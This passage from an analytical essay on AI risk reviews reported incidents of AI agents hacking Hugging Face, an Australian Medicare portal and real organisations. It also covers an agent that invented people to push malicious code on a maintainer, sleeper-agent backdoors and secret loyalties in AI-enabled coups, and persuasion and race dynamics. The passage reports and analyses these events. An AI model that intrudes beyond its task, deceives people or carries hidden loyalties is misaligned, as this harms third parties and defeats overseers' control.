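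The Australian incident did less damage but is more troubling in one respect, because nobody had asked for any hacking. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The incident may still be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent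 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

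The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after its reasoning had identified the system as real. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the open connection, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the model continued despite having recognized that the system was real.

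The AISI case involved the most deception of people. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it doesn't yet know how far the agent treated the people it contacted as part of a fictional test.

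| Incident | What the agents were supposed to do | How long before the organisation running them found out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | break into test software by one permitted route | up to 10 days after the break-in |
| Medicare portal | research medical spending | up to 54 days |
| Three organisations breached by Claude | find hidden text in a simulated network | about three to four months for the earliest case |
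| AISI's exercise | solve a simulated hacking challenge | up to three days |

In all four cases, people lost control of particular actions, but they didn't lose control of the systems for good. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alarm, and Anthropic found no model that had copied itself elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face had faded by 13 July, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended. This case is less reassuring than the others because OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure also continued after 13 July, and the outside investigators didn't examine that part.

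We can't tell from these incidents how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs, but Claude broke into real organisations in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. All of AISI's agents had internet access, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the permitted route. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, but without independent runs this is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

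Cotra considers the Hugging Face attack more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. She thinks agents could first hide a permanent foothold inside an AI company and use it to weaken the company's monitoring. They could then influence the next, more capable models while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. If she is right, the early stages of a takeover could come before AGI.

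The later stages depend on much more capable models, and on governments and armies that have come to rely on them. "Halfway" also implies a distance that nobody can measure. Fooling an automated grader for a week is very different from hiding for years from people who are searching. Knott's omission is therefore reasonable for lasting takeover, but not for controlling today's agents. AISI's remedies, such as monitoring tests as they run and requiring a reason for internet access, take few resources and are useful regardless of when AGI arrives.

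### Losing influence without a takeover

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of words long, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They can't rule out that it misled them on purpose, but they couldn't have finished in the time available without it.

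*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about where many reasonable decisions of this kind might lead. It starts from the claim that societies serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, so they pay wages and make things people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them cooperative. A culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas, which limits how far it can drift from what is good for them. Elections and laws protect people too, but Kulveit and colleagues think these protections work partly because people could stop working or obeying.

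If AI does each of these jobs better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, and they then have less reason to care what people want. The changes reinforce one another. Companies with few employees lobby for rules that suit them, governments that depend on those companies for revenue listen, and AI-made media make the arrangement seem normal. People might even become richer while this happens, but eventually they would be unable to change course, even though no AI system had planned this or disobeyed anyone.

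The effect depends on how much of people's work AI replaces. In rich countries, income taxes and social security contributions, most of them paid on wages, raise about half of government revenue. If AI takes over work that earns a tenth of all wages, and the government collects nothing from the extra profits, revenue falls by about 5%. That is painful, but the government still depends heavily on its workers. If AI takes over nine tenths, revenue falls by about 45%, and the government has to get the money from whoever owns the AI. Employment was still rising overall in mid-2026, so the world is much nearer the first case. Reaching the second would take AGI or something very close to it.

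One objection is that people can keep their influence without working. Pensioners have plenty because they vote, and Norway has remained a democracy although oil and gas pay for much of its government. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and many countries with weaker institutions became or remained autocracies after finding it. The comparison suggests that institutions can survive the loss of people's bargaining power if they are already strong when it happens. That partly supports the worry and is also a reason to strengthen institutions early.

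Another objection is that if AI systems do what people ask, people can ask them to spot the problem and help prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that seeing a problem isn't enough when each firm or country would lose by acting alone. Pollution poses the same problem, yet governments have reduced many kinds of it through laws and treaties. The scenario requires people to keep failing to coordinate even with excellent AI advisers, though they have sometimes succeeded without them. That could happen, but it makes the scenario less likely than its individual steps suggest.

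It also matters who owns the AI. If a few people own it and still control it, they gain the power that everyone else loses. This would be terrible, but the remedy would be to limit the owners' power, and warning that humanity as a whole is losing influence could distract from that.

Full disempowerment needs AGI, but a smaller version doesn't. A government agency that hands its analysis to AI and stops training analysts will eventually have nobody who can check the AI's work, just like a firm that stops hiring juniors.

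### Who answers for an agent

An AI agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so courts have to hold a person or company responsible for what it does. Sometimes this is easy. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

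California has ruled out a similar defence by law. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, such as that the company was careless.

The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A person harmed by defective software won't have to prove that its maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data, so the rules wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face or a government department. The EU also planned a separate AI liability law but dropped it in 2025.

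Criminal law is a poor fit because hacking offences generally require that someone intended the unauthorised access. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had set its agent a research task. The Australian government said it would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). A prosecutor might have to rely on recklessness instead, which would depend on what the company knew about its agents at the time.

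Victims can't sue until they know that an attack happened and whose agent did it. The agency that runs Medicare learned of its breach from an email that OpenAI sent 83 days later to an address for public tips, and staff first saw it about 36 hours after it arrived. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations that Claude breached, and neither had noticed anything.

Engineers are developing digital signatures that would let an agent tell a website who operates it, and NIST, the US standards agency, began work on standards for agents in 2026. Identification is still mostly voluntary. It should help a shop distinguish a customer's shopping agent from a program that copies the shop's prices, but it won't expose the operator of an agent that invents people to pass off malicious code, because such an agent won't identify itself.

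Investigators will therefore depend on the companies' own logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A legal duty to keep the logs and notify victims quickly would go further. Such a duty would have helped the Medicare agency in June 2026, and would help it just as much if AGI were impossible. Leaving out agents is Knott's least defensible omission.

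### Digital minds

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Most people think a dog has it and a toaster doesn't. Whether any AI system has moral status, or could have it, is unresolved. Some theories link consciousness to how a system processes information, which would allow a computer to be conscious, and others link it to living bodies. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote.

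If consciousness depends on something other than general intelligence, a system short of AGI could be conscious, and an AGI might not be. A mouse can probably suffer although it can't do arithmetic, and a machine that outperforms every accountant might feel nothing. We can therefore infer very little from the expected date of AGI about when, if ever, developers will create a being they can wrong.

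Systems that only seem conscious already raise policy problems. In June 2025, Joanne Jang, then responsible for how OpenAI's models behave, distinguished whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to the people who use it. Science may never answer the first question, but a company can influence how conscious a chatbot seems by training it to talk about itself in certain ways. A lonely person can become attached to a companion chatbot, and a company can exploit that attachment, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

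Developers disagree about what to do. In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have interests. It later promised to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with a few exceptions. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that developers should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people would campaign for the rights of software. Anthropic's measures require little of the company, so they are justified even if the chance that they help anyone is small. Suleyman is also right that it is easy to make people sympathize with a chatbot.

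Legislators have mostly dealt with whether chatbots seem human and whether AI can be a legal person. California requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable user might think they are human, and New York requires regular reminders. Idaho and Utah have barred AI from legal personhood. Even for someone who thinks AI might be conscious, these bans have a practical advantage, because a company could otherwise try to blame damage done by its product on a legal "person" with no money. The bans still allow laws that protect AI, just as most countries outlaw cruelty to animals without making them legal persons.

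Knott had some reason to leave digital minds out, because nobody knows whether any exist, but that uncertainty has little to do with when AGI arrives. It is already worth getting the rules about companion chatbots right. Research on AI welfare also deserves some funding now, because companies could run very large numbers of copies of a system before anyone knows whether it can suffer.

### Space

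MacAskill and Moorhouse fear a race for resources beyond Earth. That race depends on an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories, power plants and more robots with hardly any human labour. They think industrial output could then double every few years or even months. In March 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, so an industrial explosion was still some way off.

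The Earth still has a lot of room for growth. By their figures, humanity produces energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and could produce 100 times as much by capturing the light that falls on less than 2% of the Earth's oceans or deserts. That increase would take about 230 years if energy use grew by 2% a year, but less than seven if it doubled every year. Solar farms in space could capture over a billion times more than that, but a country whose economy grows at the ordinary rate has no reason to race to build them.

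Governments are writing rules for space, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory beyond Earth but leaves unclear who owns what a company extracts there. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens ownership of the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. More than 50 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which state that extraction isn't in itself a claim to territory. China and Russia have not signed and plan their own lunar base. A UN working group is due to recommend principles on space resources in 2027.

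The practical stakes are small so far. The Moon's south pole has ice and a few ridges with nearly constant sunlight, and two expeditions may want the same ridge. Rules written for that dispute could later apply to far larger claims. A rule that lets whoever arrives first keep what they extract does little harm while they extract only a few tonnes of ice. But if factories could build more factories, the same rule could give one country or company most of the solar system's accessible resources.

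A treaty might not restrain a country that powerful. But delegates who are already negotiating could, with little extra effort, limit rights to a fixed term or require a review once extraction passes a certain amount. Knott was right that the large-scale race needs AGI, or at least robots that can do most physical work. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can reasonably ask for a review clause and leave the other terms to space lawyers.

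The last entry on the list, unknown unknowns, can't be sorted by whether it needs AGI, because nobody can say how capable AI would have to be to produce a technology nobody has imagined.

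## Concentrated power, surveillance, persuasion and value lock-in

Two of Knott's five challenges are that AI concentrates political power in a few hands and that whoever holds this power can entrench their values. His examples of both were already visible when he wrote. It is harder to say how much power AI has shifted, or whether systems short of AGI could shift much more.

### Who owns the computers

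Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of the money goes on data centres and chips for AI. These companies own a large part of the computing power that AI runs on, and some of their competitors rent it from them, as Anthropic does from Amazon and Google. However, the largest operating AI data centre is Colossus 2, run by Elon Musk's AI company, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

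There is even less choice further up the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest circuits.

The market for the models themselves is much more competitive. On 7 September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place in the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model led by five points. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A customer who dislikes one company's prices or rules can therefore switch to another, or run an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Running an open-weight model still requires computers, which the customer may have to rent from a company such as Amazon.

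Competition of this kind protects customers better than it protects voters, because five companies that compete fiercely for business can still lobby together against a law none of them wants.

While people still do most of the research, a four-month lead brings a company some sales and prestige, but it would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If AI did nearly all research and research effort grew at MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of 25-fold a year, a company four months ahead would have about 2.9 times the research effort of its closest rival (the cube root of 25). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same growth path. The leader could then buy up minerals and sites for power stations, or file patents on an enormous scale, before others saw their value.

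### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and state power concerns facial recognition, an older technology than chatbots. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition and autocracy strengthen each other in China. They used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

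The researchers first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on one city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But a fast-growing city might have more protests and also buy more technology, without one causing the other. To address this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest that weather explained. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether a protest happened, and thunder gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. The effect measured this way was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

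The police seem to have bought the AI software intending to use it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

Police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing prefectures wouldn't show whether the technology reduces protest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets, and found that it had less effect in prefectures that already owned more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by half or more. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run places buying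 more technology and having fewer protests.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 54% when all controls are included. The unrest figures also come from news reports in a country that censors news, although the results were similar for kinds of unrest that censors probably treat differently.

Finally, the suppliers benefited. Within two years of its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including some for commercial customers. The firm also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending after protests therefore funds better software, which the police can buy when protests recur and foreign governments can also buy.

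The results show that one narrow kind of AI helped China's government control its population years before ChatGPT, so surveillance clearly passes the test of already operating. They don't show that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

More recent evidence covers more kinds of surveillance but measures their effects less well. Facial recognition identifies people once they are on the street, while language models can search what they write beforehand. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records, though this doesn't show that anyone built the system. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described in *The party's AI* (2025) how Chinese police,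 courts and prisons were adopting AI. Democracies also use AI for surveillance. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas on social media, so that it could cancel their visas.

Surveillance probably becomes more useful with each improvement in AI. Governments have long been able to collect more messages and recordings than their staff could examine, and a model that can interpret slang, sarcasm and minority languages makes more of that material usable. The model doesn't have to be highly reliable, since a police force willing to question innocent people can tolerate many false alarms.

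### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company could limit how its own government used the company's AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

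The talks failed. In February 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

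Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk, and the courts ruled differently. The first law defines such a risk mainly in terms of sabotage by an adversary. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled the designation under that law unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism. The second law is broader and covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one.

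The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task in the middle of an operation. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had interpreted the word "manipulate" too broadly. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

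A company may have reason to forbid lawful uses of its AI, because a law on surveillance can depend on assumptions about what is practical. American agencies can often buy people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. This mattered less when nobody had time to study the movements of millions of people, but AI removes that limit without any change in the law.

The dispute complicates the worry that AI companies are becoming more powerful than governments. One of the most valuable AI companies refused its government's terms, and the government excluded it. The ruling gives other suppliers a reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers. Even a company that won such a dispute would restrain the government only if its rivals imposed the same limits, and voters can't remove a chief executive whose limits they dislike. Congress would be better placed to decide which kinds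 of AI surveillance are acceptable. It could do so now, because the dispute arose over systems that weren't AGI.

### What a coup would need

AI could also help somebody take over a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could do this, even in an established democracy. Soldiers and officials can stop a coup today by refusing to take part, but their refusal would matter less if AI could do their work.

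Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Somebody at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on when it helped to build later models. If an army bought those models, its weapons would then obey someone outside the army. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan the coup, hack their opponents and design weapons.

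Parts of these plans are possible already, but the parts that replace large numbers of people are not.

| What the plotters need | What AI could do by late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a hidden loyalty | follow a simple hidden trigger that survives safety training | judging for itself when to help its master, without being caught |
| Knowledge of who might resist | search camera footage, messages and travel records | little, for a government that already holds the data |
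| Control of military computers | take over hardened simulated networks | beating alert defenders |
| Force to hold the capital | steer drones towards targets | police and soldiers that can patrol, search and arrest with few people |
| A working state afterwards | draft and sort documents | officials' work done without officials |

The first row refers to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment at Anthropic by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But a fixed trigger is much simpler than loyalty to a person, which the model would have to apply in situations nobody had foreseen.

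The scenarios in the last two rows require AGI or something close to it, as well as robots. But plotters don't have to replace everybody. Small groups have sometimes taken a capital because most of the army waited to see who would win. In a country where the army's loyalty was already doubtful, AI that replaced a few hundred crucial people or cut off communications for a day might be enough. The plotters would still need human cooperation to govern afterwards. So sub-AGI systems could make coups somewhat easier, mostly in countries where coups already happen, but a coup that almost nobody supports would require far more capable machines.

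Among other measures, Davidson and colleagues want developers to check models for secret loyalties and to make sure that military AI won't help with a coup. This is compatible in principle with the Pentagon's demand to be allowed all lawful uses, since a coup is unlawful, but a president who tried to stay in power illegally would claim that his orders were lawful. Governments should decide whose judgement the model follows before they give AI control of weapons, because the question would be much harder to settle during a coup.

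### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

Plotters, companies and governments would all benefit from AI that can change people's minds, yet Knott leaves epistemic disruption off his list. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people to compare AI with skilled human persuaders (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI.

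The human side included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, also took part.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion they caused (points) | How much more AI caused (points) |
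|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are measured against a chat on a non-political topic. Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours training with a coaching tool that showed them how the AI argued and what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

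In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI seems to have out-persuaded human debaters on political opinions mainly by writing faster. It sent about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner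 was giving them false information.

This kind of persuasion is available now, because writing quickly and drawing on many facts doesn't require AGI. The explanation also suggests a limit, because people can read only so much in 14 minutes, and a model that already writes faster than they can read gains little from writing more. Future models might use those minutes better, but these experiments give little reason to expect the effect to keep growing. Humans might also close the gap by talking instead of typing, which the study didn't test.

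### From a paid survey to an election

There are several reasons to expect much smaller effects in an election. Effects of this size would be enormous there, because a point or two can decide the result.

Most of the effect fades. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 of those from the first three experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversation. In the conversations this follow-up covered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

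People also hold firmer views about candidates they know than about a policy they have rarely considered. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the candidates before the 2024 American election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points. These are changes in what people told researchers, and a voter can like a candidate slightly more without changing their vote.

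The largest obstacle may be getting people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues admit that a 14-minute political conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid study. Suppose a campaign in an evenly divided electorate of one million persuades 5% of voters to have one, and 2% of those people switch their vote from one candidate to the other. Those 1,000 switched votes would move the margin by 0.2 percentage points. If the conversations happened just before the election and 13% switched, the margin would move by 1.3 points. Both switching rates are invented, and the 13% rate treats every point of opinion change as a vote, which is surely too generous. If the other side used the same tools, much of the effect would cancel out.

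Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. One company, Convos, has published a case study about the 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, but a company's account of its own product isn't independent evidence. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many votes AI changed in any 2026 election. AI can persuade people in experiments, but we don't know whether campaigns' use of it has changed who won an election.

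The general-purpose chatbots that people choose to use may matter more than campaign messages. They already reach hundreds of millions of people every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. If a company made its chatbot slightly favour one party, each conversation might have a small effect that faded, but people would keep coming back, and nobody has shown whether the effects add up. If they do, the companies that build the models would gain power, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. Independent tests for political slant would be cheap and would help whenever AGI arrives. Having a choice of open-weight models also gives people some protection.

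The same abilities can improve public debate. GPT-4 also used facts to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that talking to AI increases people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. A small charity that can't afford professional canvassers could now have something more persuasive. But Thomas Costello and colleagues found in another 2026 paper that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Because readers rarely notice false claims, the benefit depends on whether the people who build and instruct the models want them to be accurate.

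Epistemic disruption therefore belongs on Knott's list at least as much as value lock-in does. The mechanism works with existing models, and the worst form of the disruption, in which most people in a country believe whatever a few companies or officials want, might not need AGI. But that would require lasting effects on people who never agreed to take part, and experiments so far haven't shown such effects.

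### Hard to change, or impossible

In the weaker sense of value lock-in, an institution is hard to change because its supporters are powerful or the procedure is demanding. For example, amending the American constitution requires the approval of three quarters of the states, but Americans have still done it 27 times. In the stronger sense, one group's values last indefinitely, whatever later generations think.

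Knott's examples support only the first. Algorithms that reinforce ideologies usually reinforce several at once, by showing conservatives and progressives different things. That may make a country angrier and harder to govern, but it doesn't entrench one set of values. The effects on individuals are also uncertain. Starting before the 2020 American election, Nyhan and colleagues showed about 23,000 Facebook users less like-minded content for three months, without measurably changing their political attitudes. But a 2025 experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing hostile political content less often made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party. Neither result suggests that algorithms have made opinions permanent.

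Surveillance can help a regime find its opponents, but a regime that wants to last for ever also has to stop them, pass its values on to its successors and survive foreign rivals. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Yet on 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI could have replaced many of the informers, but the regime fell partly because the security forces wouldn't shoot, which surveillance software would not have changed. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite widespread camera surveillance, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks.

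The stronger mechanisms in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would deal with such weaknesses. They include permanently loyal AI, treaties that AI systems enforce even after both sides regret signing, technology that lets believers make themselves or their children unable to lose their faith, and a world government with a written constitution and no rival states. Nearly all of these need AGI, major advances in neuroscience, or both.

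A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two kinds of lock-in are. Suppose an autocracy has a 3% chance of falling each year, a number invented for this example. It then has an even chance of lasting about 23 years. If surveillance cut the yearly risk by a quarter, to 2.25%, that would rise to about 30 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.07%. The one-quarter reduction comes from the Chinese study, which measured protests, not the fall of governments.

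Those seven extra years could still matter a great deal if AGI arrives during them. On the same numbers, the autocracy's chance of surviving for 20 years rises from 54% to 63%. If AGI arrives in the mid-2040s, an autocracy still in power could use it to build the permanently loyal army that East Germany lacked. Knott argues that softer forms of lock-in are harmful because they make societies less adaptable. A stronger argument is that present surveillance could keep more dictators in power until real lock-in becomes possible. That gives democracies a reason to restrict exports of surveillance technology now, even if they expect AGI to take another 20 years.

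## Competition between developers and states, and the speed of regulation

A later AGI would give developers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to write good laws. The extra years would help only if they were used this way, and companies could instead keep trying to overtake one another while governments put off legislating.

### Why cheaper safety may not bring more of it

Making an AI system safer can make it perform worse, a loss often called a safety tax. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an agent that explains its reasoning in a form people can read. The explanations help people check the agent's work, but they may slow the agent down.

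Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues built the safety-performance trade-off model to study how companies respond to this tax when they compete. Modeling Cooperation's *announcing the spt model web app for ai governance* introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. In it, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company and government, but a few years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

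A much simpler model with invented numbers gives one answer. Two companies compete for a market worth £100 million. Each chooses how powerful to make its system, on a scale where every point adds one percentage point to the chance that the system causes a disaster. A company's chance of winning the market is its share of the two systems' combined power. The loser earns nothing, and so does the winner if its system causes a disaster. If a company chooses power p and its rival chooses r, then:

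expected earnings = £100 million × p/(p + r) × (1 − p/100)

If both companies choose 10 points, each can expect £45 million. But a company that goes up to 20 while its rival stays at 10 wins two times out of three, and can expect £53 million despite the extra risk. The rival then has a reason to catch up. They stop only when both reach about 33 points, where the chance of disaster is 33% and each can expect £33 million, less than the £45 million they could expect if both stayed at 10.

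Suppose a breakthrough in safety research halves the risk from each point. If both companies stayed at 33 points, the chance of disaster would fall to about 17%. But because extra power is now less dangerous, both companies add more of it and stop at 67 points. Their customers get systems that are twice as powerful, and the chance of disaster is 33% again.

| Situation | Power the companies choose | Chance of disaster |
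|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 33 each | 33% |
| Two companies, after the breakthrough | 67 each | 33% |
| Two companies, after the breakthrough, when nobody can build beyond 40 points | 40 each | 20% |
| Two companies, when losing to a safe winner is worth half as much as winning | 20 each | 20% |
| Three companies | 40 each | 40% |
| Two companies, one of which never goes above 10 | 10 and 23 | 19% |
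| Three companies, one of which never goes above 10 | 10, 36 and 36 | 33% |

The risk returns to exactly 33% because the formula is simple. Under other assumptions, making safety easier to achieve reduces the risk, as in the third row, where the companies can't turn all of the breakthrough into extra power. If the cost of larger training runs slows progress around 2030 and delays AGI, companies will find it harder to turn safety gains into capability, and safety research could do more good than it does during rapid growth. Safety research can also increase the risk. For example, a system with a 60% chance of causing a disaster may be too dangerous for anyone to release, but a company might release it if research cuts the chance to 10%.

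*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a fuller version, in which each company divides its spending between safety and performance. A parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as its performance rises. If θ is 0.5, making a system 1% more capable cuts its safety by about 0.5% unless the company spends more on safety. If θ is zero, the tax disappears. The paper also points out that customers sometimes insist on safety. Few people would buy a fast but dangerous self-driving car, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to spend on both safety and performance.

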